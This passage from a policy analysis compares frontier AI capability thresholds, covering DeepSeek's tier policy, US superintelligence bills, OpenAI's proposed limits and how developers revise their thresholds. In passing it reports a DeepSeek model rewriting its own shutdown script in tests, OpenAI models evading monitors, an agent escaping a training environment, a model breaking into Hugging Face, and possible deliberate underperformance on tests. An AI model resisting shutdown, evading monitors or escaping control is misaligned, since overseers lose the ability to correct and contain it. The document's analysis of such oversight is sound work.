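| Baseline | None stated | Tools of 2021 | None stated | Progress in 2024, for the fivefold route |
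| Relation | Lowers technical barriers | Assists | Acts without human approval and help | Outperforms people, or speeds up progress fivefold |
| Breadth or reliability | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" | None stated | "Several months", for the fivefold route |

The Shanghai wording covers both novice and expert uplift, since a threat actor could be a student or a state laboratory. In practice, the difference from OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because both organisations test whether models can find errors in laboratory protocols and then have to infer from written answers what a person could do in a laboratory.

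The Beijing line and OpenAI's Critical threshold are much further apart. Suppose a coding agent has access to its own weights and an account with a cloud provider. It may be able to copy itself without anyone's approval, which crosses the Beijing line. If it does research no better than a junior engineer, OpenAI's threshold would not cover it. Better access controls could bring the same agent back below the Beijing line without changing its skills.

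The word "assistance" also makes the Beijing line stricter. If a company approved a model's plan to train its successor and the model then did all the work, it would have had human approval but no human assistance. An automated researcher like the one OpenAI hopes to build might cross the line for this reason, depending on how much people still contributed.

### Promises without thresholds

Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MLex (2025) reported that the number of Chinese signatories had increased significantly by February 2025. Signatories committed to publishing safety frameworks, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which dates from after September 2025, lists twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese.

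Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate set of commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes these as closely mirroring the Seoul text. The resemblance is clearest for general practices. AGORA's summary of the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists safety teams, rigorous testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and research. A company could do all of these without deciding what level of capability would stop a release.

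National guidance has become more specific about extreme risks. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a significant evolution that adds coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a rubric for grading risks. The committee also added a principle about preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

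TC260 drafted *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) a year later under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that it shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It also raises the question of whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. The same worry led Anthropic to set a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, but the preface gives no pace at which a developer would have to act. An appendix sets out principles for grading risks, which help organisations decide which risks matter most but don't specify a capability that triggers a duty.

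Officials may eventually have test scores to use for such a purpose. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had started to build a safety benchmark. The concerns he lists include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are very different from helping someone make a weapon.

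### DeepSeek's comparison with other models

Individual companies began to fill the gap in late 2026. In November, three contributors from Z.AI and five from Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December. DeepSeek approves open weights separately from its website and its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses a model), because it cannot withdraw weights that people have downloaded, and those weights do not include the filters on its servers.

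DeepSeek assigns each model a tier in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) give the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
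|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, with a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

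DeepSeek's policy takes its red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. A model's tier determines how closely DeepSeek examines it, and DeepSeek uses the red lines to decide whether an L3 model can be released. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

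Comparing two models on the same test can take an afternoon, while a laboratory trial with novices takes months. DeepSeek also compares models within each area, which partly accounts for the uneven abilities that make overall scores misleading. A model that is mediocre overall can still reach L3 for cyberattacks.

The disadvantage is that the tiers move as other models improve. The scores below are invented and refer to one risk area.

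| Invented case | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| After DeepSeek releases that model | 70 | 80 | 69 | L1 |
| Two years later | 95 | 120 | 90 | L1 |

The model that scores 69 would have been L2 a little earlier, and the one that scores 90 would have been L3. DeepSeek's approach is reasonable if all that matters is how much a release adds, since an attacker gains little from a model that scores 69 when one that scores 70 is already available. But modest increases can add up over successive releases, a problem that OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids.

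The red line is meant to prevent that, because it does not depend on what rivals have released. However, DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If the red line in the example were at 85, the model that scores 90 would be past it and still qualify for the standard procedure. DeepSeek's staff might notice, because the company tests every model in all four areas, without the server's filters, before releasing it openly. The extra harm would be limited, as someone must already have released the model that scores 95, but it might still be considerable if the new model were small enough to run on an ordinary computer and the older one were not.

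The tiers are likely to be stricter in practice than this example suggests. Whenever DeepSeek has made the strongest open model, any successor that improves on it in a risk area will be at least L2. The L3 threshold could also be lower than it seems, because closed models refuse many dangerous requests. If DeepSeek tested its own model without filters and a rival's through the ordinary API, it could mistakenly put a much weaker model in L3, though that error would be on the side of caution.

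The tests without filters matter for loss of control as well as misuse. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. The higher figure is the relevant one for someone who downloads the weights.

DeepSeek also distinguishes between a model's ability to deceive people and its tendency to do so, as Liu (刘, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The distinction makes sense for a model on the company's own servers, but it is less reassuring for a model with open weights, because anyone who has the weights can retrain it to behave differently. Capability is probably the safer basis for decisions about open models.

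### Who decides and who can check

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, product and operations as well as the safety, legal and policy teams. DeepSeek can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. It separates the teams that evaluate safety from those that manage releases, but some committee members, like OpenAI's leaders, will have commercial reasons to want a release.

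DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, so outsiders cannot work out a model's tier or its distance from a red line. The company has promised that each future model card will describe the risks it evaluated and why it released the model, but it has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. This is more than it offered in 2025, when the South China Morning Post, as cited by Digitimes, reported that DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of extreme risks without publishing it. Experts told the newspaper that Chinese companies withhold such results partly to protect market confidence.

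Liu doubts whether companies will keep promises of this kind when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first real test will probably come with an L3 model, because DeepSeek would then have to withhold the weights of its best model or explain in the model card why releasing them was safe.

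## Superhuman capability in bills and proposed limits

Some definitions are meant to cover only systems that outperform the best people. Two bills in the US Congress and a public statement from October 2025 define superintelligence by comparing a system with people, but they differ in which people and what range of tasks the comparison covers. A system that proves famous conjectures but fails most freelance projects would probably count as superintelligent under one of the bills, but not under the statement. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting how far models may exceed people, but did not say where the first limit should be.

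### Two bills and a public statement

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 September 2025. Under their bill, a system is an artificial superintelligence if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate effectively by itself for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
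- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

The bill's duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the model meets this definition. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would assess whether models could become superintelligent and draw up options for Congress, including nationalisation. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that works on catastrophic AI risk, welcomed the bill and found only small problems with it. AGORA's copy of the U.S. Senate text, collected in February 2026, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

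A bill unveiled by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers systems whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Much of the wording is the same as Hawley and Blumenthal's, but "a broad range" replaces "most", and meeting either condition is enough.

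Other descriptions of the bill leave out the word "match". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, and Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders' own office as referring to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The bill would ban a system that only equals people if the summary is right, but not if these descriptions are. The summary is probably the better guide because it reads more like a statutory definition.

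The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to deceive people, modify a system's own functions, or provide "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call's description gives no reference person or baseline for the uplift. Without them, a model that gives a novice a little help could fall under the ban.

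The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a much higher threshold. Its signatories, more than 71,000 by the institute's count, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The call does not define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lowers this to "most cognitive tasks".

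| Definition | Comparison group | Breadth | Margin over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "Human" performance, not specified further | "Most domains or tasks" | None; matching is enough |
| Sanders–Casar bill, cognitive condition | The same | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | None; matching is enough |
| October 2025 statement | "All humans" | "Essentially all cognitive tasks" | "Significantly" |

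"Human" performance could mean that of a typical adult or of the best expert in each field. "All humans" rules out the typical adult but is still ambiguous. It could mean each person individually, so that the system has to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law. It could also mean everyone working together, which is far more demanding because the people in a field collectively know things that its leading expert does not. The first reading is more natural, since people usually compare individuals when they talk about performance on a task.

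Definitions outside the bills vary as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". OpenAI has written about AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", according to a news article reposted on europe.pub. OpenAI's comparison group improves with every release, because a new model would have to beat an expert using the previous one.

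### Mathematical proofs and freelance projects

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In October OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

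The same companies' models still fail at a lot of ordinary paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, and measures how often reviewers consider the result at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported at launch that Claude Fable 5.2 met this standard on 41.3% of projects. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

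The proof and the 41.3% may come from different versions of Claude. But suppose a single system had both records.

| Definition | Does the system meet it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal, "most domains or tasks" | Depends on who "human" is | It matches professionals on fewer than half the projects, but would beat a typical person on most |
| Sanders–Casar, cognitive condition | Probably | Research mathematics and two fifths of projects from many professions are arguably "a broad range" |
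| Sanders–Casar, disempowerment condition | Unknown | Neither record tests it |
| October 2025 statement | No | It fails far too many tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | The same |
| OpenAI's phrase about assisted humans | Not on this evidence | The proof came from an assisted human |

The index fits the bills' wording well because "at least as good" is close to "match". It also shows how much the comparison group matters. A person picked at random would score close to zero, because they could not produce both architectural drawings and an animated film to a professional standard. The professionals who did the original work met the standard by definition, each in their own field. Nobody has all of their skills, so a definition based on the best person in each field compares the system with a group that no individual could match either.

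Even if a court settled who "human" refers to, it would need a list of tasks to decide what "most" means. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of mathematical problems and 41% of freelance projects. If the list has equal numbers of each, the system succeeds at about 66% of the tasks, which counts as "most", but if only a tenth of the list is mathematical problems, it succeeds at about 46%, which does not. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no list of tasks. This does little harm while the term has no legal consequences, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later used the definition in a ban.

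Alpöge guided the approach to the proof in the table's last row until, by Alpöge's account, Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof is good evidence that a mathematician working with Claude can do what no mathematician had done in 167 years. It is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone, and it doesn't show that Claude could outperform a mathematician who was using Claude.

If the Sanders–Casar summary reflects the bill, the ban would probably cover models that companies already sell. Supporters can argue that the limit has to be set well below the dangerous level of capability, because a ban that took effect only once a system had clearly surpassed everyone would be too late if that system could resist being shut down. Cappelletti quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking in a personal capacity, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current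 path. For anyone who believes that, losing some useful products matters little by comparison.

But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, which is hard to reconcile with such a low threshold. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The case for a safety margin is reasonable, but it supports a low threshold with clear wording. "A broad range" is too vague for a criminal offence, because a developer could not tell in advance which models its staff would face prison for building.

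### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

The idea of a cap had been circulating before OpenAI adopted it. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, reported that several speakers at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley in early October, suggested limiting how intelligent future systems may become but gave few details. OpenAI's leaders had long favoured special treatment for the most powerful systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes an earlier post in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

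On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman, now OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed two principles. The first is, in OpenAI's words, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Constantin reported that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

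That last condition could make the limit partly circular. If "human abilities" includes what people can do with AI tools, then better AI increases those abilities, which justifies a higher limit. The limit would then constrain only the gap between the newest model and people using slightly older ones. If the phrase means unaided ability, better AI would hardly raise the limit in this way.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is the most practical part of the proposal because it doesn't require measuring how much cleverer a model is than a person. Evaluators can tell a model to hide a forbidden action and count how often the monitor misses it. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes evaded monitors in OpenAI's tests, so models the company has released may already be close to such a limit, or past it, depending on how many misses are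 acceptable. A capable model might also do badly on purpose when it recognises the test, so a low number of misses would be weaker evidence than a high number.

OpenAI would use perplexity to track progress. Perplexity ranks models against one another, and the figures OpenAI published on 22 November include no human score. To turn a perplexity value into a limit "relative to people", someone would first have to find out what models at that value can do that people cannot. The limit would also need frequent review, because at the rate of improvement METR calculated from those figures, models would reach a limit 0.05 below OpenAI's best current loss in about four months.

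Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. For example, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But the same competitive pressure makes a proposal without an enforcer weak, because it gives every company a reason to keep going. Newton pointed out that no single company or country could impose a cap, and that the US government actively opposed one. The accord that AI leaders had signed with President Trump shortly before was only "morally binding".

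Most of the published reactions, several of which Mowshowitz collected, concern the perplexity figures and came before the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits, and a colleague of hers, speaking personally, considered it much better than computation alone because models now gain so much from using computation more efficiently. Mowshowitz supports publishing the scores but notes that they leave out the later stages of training and are hard to compare between companies that use different training data and divide up text differently. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

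Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, responded to the proposal itself, calling OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is close to right about the post, because a limit with no number and no enforcer does not stop anyone. But it goes too far as a criticism of the idea, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards would be a real constraint if an independent body judged the demonstration. Downes would have a strong case if each company judged its own, as OpenAI did when it released Astra at its Critical threshold.

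### Measuring ability above the human level

A more basic argument against all superhuman thresholds is that judges cannot confirm a system has crossed one when its work is beyond their understanding. To decide whether a system has surpassed the best people, someone has to compare its work with theirs and recognise which is better. Judges who do not understand the system's work cannot tell an excellent answer from a plausible wrong one.

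Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, adds that a definition of artificial general intelligence like OpenAI's, which refers to outperforming humans at economically valuable work, takes all its standards "from the beings the system is supposed to surpass". He also denies that anyone has shown intelligence to be a quantity. An IQ score gives a person's position within a group, so a score of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as 70. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how far a system exceeds people.

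The argument is weaker against the two bills than against the statement. If a definition only requires a system to match people, experts can judge the work because it is at their own level. They have to assess work they could not have done only if the definition requires the system to be significantly or vastly better.

Even then, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Nobody had to be as good at mathematics as the system that found the proof. Working software exploits are also easy to check, because they either give the attacker control or do not. Easy checking defeats the argument in such fields, but not in the fields where the argument matters most. Military strategies and hospital reform plans have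 no equivalent of Lean, and the graders in Anthropic's biology exercises already risked missing mistakes that only specialists could catch. A definition that covers "essentially all" tasks has to include these harder-to-check ones too.

Speed and scale can also avoid this problem. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a system, each doing ordinary expert work at ten times human speed, it gets the output of 10,000 experts. Reviewers can still check a sample of the results, because none is better than a good expert's. No individual could match that output. It would arguably make the system superhuman if the comparison is with people working together, but it would not show that the system had any idea the best expert could not have had.

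Indirect indices avoid human judges. A model's perplexity is calculated by comparing its predictions with existing text, so the score remains meaningful however good the model becomes. Brock's objection about quantities has limited force here because, as with time horizons, a threshold only requires models to be ranked in the right order. Brock considers a possible reply drawn from the work of the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, which suggests a common factor behind the scores. Among AI systems, that factor poorly predicts performance on particular tasks, as the combination of a famous proof and a 41% freelance score illustrates.

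The bigger difficulty is knowing what a given score means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, observed in response to OpenAI's perplexity figures that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. If that remains true, regulators could measure precisely when a model reached a limit without knowing whether it had passed the best human experts at anything. They would have to set the limit by testing models just below it for specific abilities, such as evading a monitor, and then allow a margin for abilities that might appear at the next step.

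## Deciding that a line has been crossed, and moving the line

Under a rule-out standard, a developer applies safeguards unless it can show that a model is below a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2025, when their models were so close to the biology thresholds that tests could not show whether they had crossed them. Company leaders still make the final decision, although outside evaluators gained better access in late 2026. Both companies have revised their thresholds, or the duties attached to them, often when their models were close to the thresholds.

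### Why developers began to rule capabilities out

The standard of proof hardly mattered while models did badly at dangerous tasks. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. The standard became important as models improved, because tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, while a safety decision needs an upper bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests adding a buffer for gains from better tools and tests.

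Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of tasks, and 60% would indicate that it has reached the threshold. The developer can rule out that the model has reached it if better tools typically add 15 percentage points, but not if they add 25, even though nobody has seen the model score 60%.

Anthropic wrote the rule-out standard into its policy, but OpenAI's 2025 framework does not require it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that a model is below a threshold if its automated scores stay under the indicative levels. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. It acted on doubt alone with ChatGPT agent and, at first, with Astra, but it could stop doing this without changing its framework.

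### What each error costs

If a developer applies safeguards to a model that does not need them, the model refuses biologists' legitimate questions and staff spend time on filters. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, describes this work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. For ASL-3, Anthropic had to build classifiers into its production systems, handle customers' complaints about false alarms, decide who should be exempt and make sure partners serving its models ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to misuse, but feels "pretty uncertain" that the goal was worth all the effort.

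If a developer wrongly treats a model as below a threshold, the safeguards are missing when people need them. In July 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Let q be the probability that the model is above the threshold, C the cost of acting, and L the harm that acting would prevent if the model is above it. Acting is worthwhile when q × L is greater than C, which means q is greater than C / L. The figures below are invented.

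| Invented case | Cost of acting (C) | Harm prevented if the model is above the threshold (L) | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on biology questions | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
| Six-month halt, rivals also halt | $2 billion | $5 billion | 40% |
| Six-month halt, rivals continue | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | 80% |

A rule-out standard makes sense for the filters, since even a 2% chance that the model is above the threshold justifies them. A halt needs much stronger evidence, especially if rivals would cause some of the same harm anyway. A company is also a biased judge, because it bears most of C while other people would suffer most of L.

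Karnofsky's main regret about the early policies concerns what he calls the "grey zone", where a developer cannot show whether a risk is low or high. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent significant risk but late enough to give a campaign for global action a realistic chance.

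This argument is persuasive for biology, where the evidence has stayed ambiguous, but less so for cybersecurity. In 25 days, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was, because anyone can check whether an exploit works. The width of the grey zone depends a lot on how easy the harm is to test.

Safeguards applied early also protect people only if they keep working. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it revised its assessment of non-novel weapons for the worse.

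### Who decides

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures. According to Williams and Freund, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must approve the company's risk report if the decision to go ahead relies partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what rivals' models already create. OpenAI's board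 can intervene but does not have to approve anything, so Anthropic's rule is stricter in that case.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicted that OpenAI would do whatever its leadership wanted, and that neither the advisory group nor the board would successfully object. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that its leaders sometimes accept a finding that goes against the company's interests. The restrictions do not test the prediction, because there is no sign that anyone had to overrule the leadership.

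### What outsiders can see

In 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified independent parties would audit its test results. According to the same critique, OpenAI ignored this promise. The 2025 framework provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

Anthropic has let METR examine such decisions since 2025, when it showed METR the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy. On 8 May 2026, METR (2026) published original and updated versions of an external review of Anthropic's first risk report. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

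In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions.

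METR had such access for its assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence that it was and was not able to discuss. But Anthropic redacted material to avoid helping other developers speed up, so readers can't check METR's conclusions for themselves. The assessment was still useful because it gave a different view from Anthropic's. METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

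On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's. The table compares these with METR's assessment at Anthropic.

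| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Access | Private risk report and extensive other internal data | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests |
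| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; it must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about models that are only in internal use |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. They are right about access, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can also decline Transluce's requests for more access, although Transluce can report each refusal.

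The programme also largely leaves out capability thresholds. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, and none has the stated purpose of checking whether a model is High or Critical, so they would not settle a dispute like the one in July over the models that attacked Hugging Face. The ban on publishing results about internal models is another limit, because OpenAI's Critical threshold imposes duties while a model is still in development. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the board's safety committee.

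### Four kinds of revision

A developer can revise a capability threshold in four ways, which differ in what happens to the models near it:

- Clarifying a threshold settles doubtful cases but leaves every clear case on the same side.
- Raising a threshold puts some models below it that were previously above it.
- Removing a threshold leaves no level in that field at which a duty begins.
- Changing the consequences leaves each model where it was but alters what the developer has to do.

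When a threshold is worded vaguely, it is hard to tell whether a revision clarifies it or raises it. Suppose the old wording leaves ten possible models in doubt and the new wording puts all ten below the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, this has the same effect as raising the threshold, because the ten models would have received safeguards under the old wording and now will not. The developer can still call the change a clarification, since no model that was clearly above or below the threshold has changed sides.

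| Change | Kind | How close models were |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion (April 2025) | Removal | Not close to High, on the published evidence |
| OpenAI replaces its "medium or below" rule for release (April 2025) | Changed consequences | OpenAI expected models to pose severe risks soon |
| Anthropic drops the entry-level researcher (February 2026) | Raised, since the replacement refers to whole teams | Tests could no longer rule it out |
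| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause (February 2026) | Changed consequences | Anthropic's leaders thought models could reach the upper thresholds within two years |
| Anthropic rewords its novel weapons threshold (May 2026) | Presented as a clarification; mostly raised | Close |
| Anthropic adds a comparison with the fastest past pace of progress (July 2026) | Raised | Close |

Developers have also made some rules stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for sabotage in February 2026, and its reworded threshold for novel weapons covers somewhat smaller catastrophes than the previous version.

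### Anthropic's version 3.0

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Regardless of what others do, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It now only recommends security strong enough to resist states. It also asks the whole industry for a "strong argument" for safety, in which the developer still bears the burden of proof but must address risk rather than capability.

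Anthropic justifies the split as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose influence over safety. Karnofsky adds that, in practice, he saw no plausible way to secure models against state-backed attackers within two years without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope the requirement did not apply soon. He also thought the prospect of triggering the requirement was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. As Williams and Freund explain, a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would force it to pause.

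The old commitments were always conditional, as Williams and Freund conclude. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

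That is true, but Anthropic used to need an exception to go ahead without the required safeguards, and invoking one would have given governments a warning. It now needs no exception, and it will adopt the stronger measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The risk reports partly replace that warning, since Anthropic has to explain in them why it is continuing. But as Williams and Freund note, a report in which a developer concludes that risk is unacceptable and still justifies a release will not provoke the same reaction as a pause.

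They disliked version 3.0 at first, then came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. This is a good criticism, because these steps would put Anthropic at little disadvantage against its rivals, so the collective action problem does not explain why Anthropic has not promised them.

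### OpenAI's adjustment clause and planned rewrite

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can lower its own requirements in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

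Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the earlier limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, and the 2025 version still requires safeguards. More importantly, OpenAI replaced a fixed risk grade with the words "sufficiently minimize", which leave more to its own judgement.

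*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes most of the document but supports the clause. It expresses no confidence that OpenAI will stay more protective than its rivals, but argues that a public promise to do so is better than nothing and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate.

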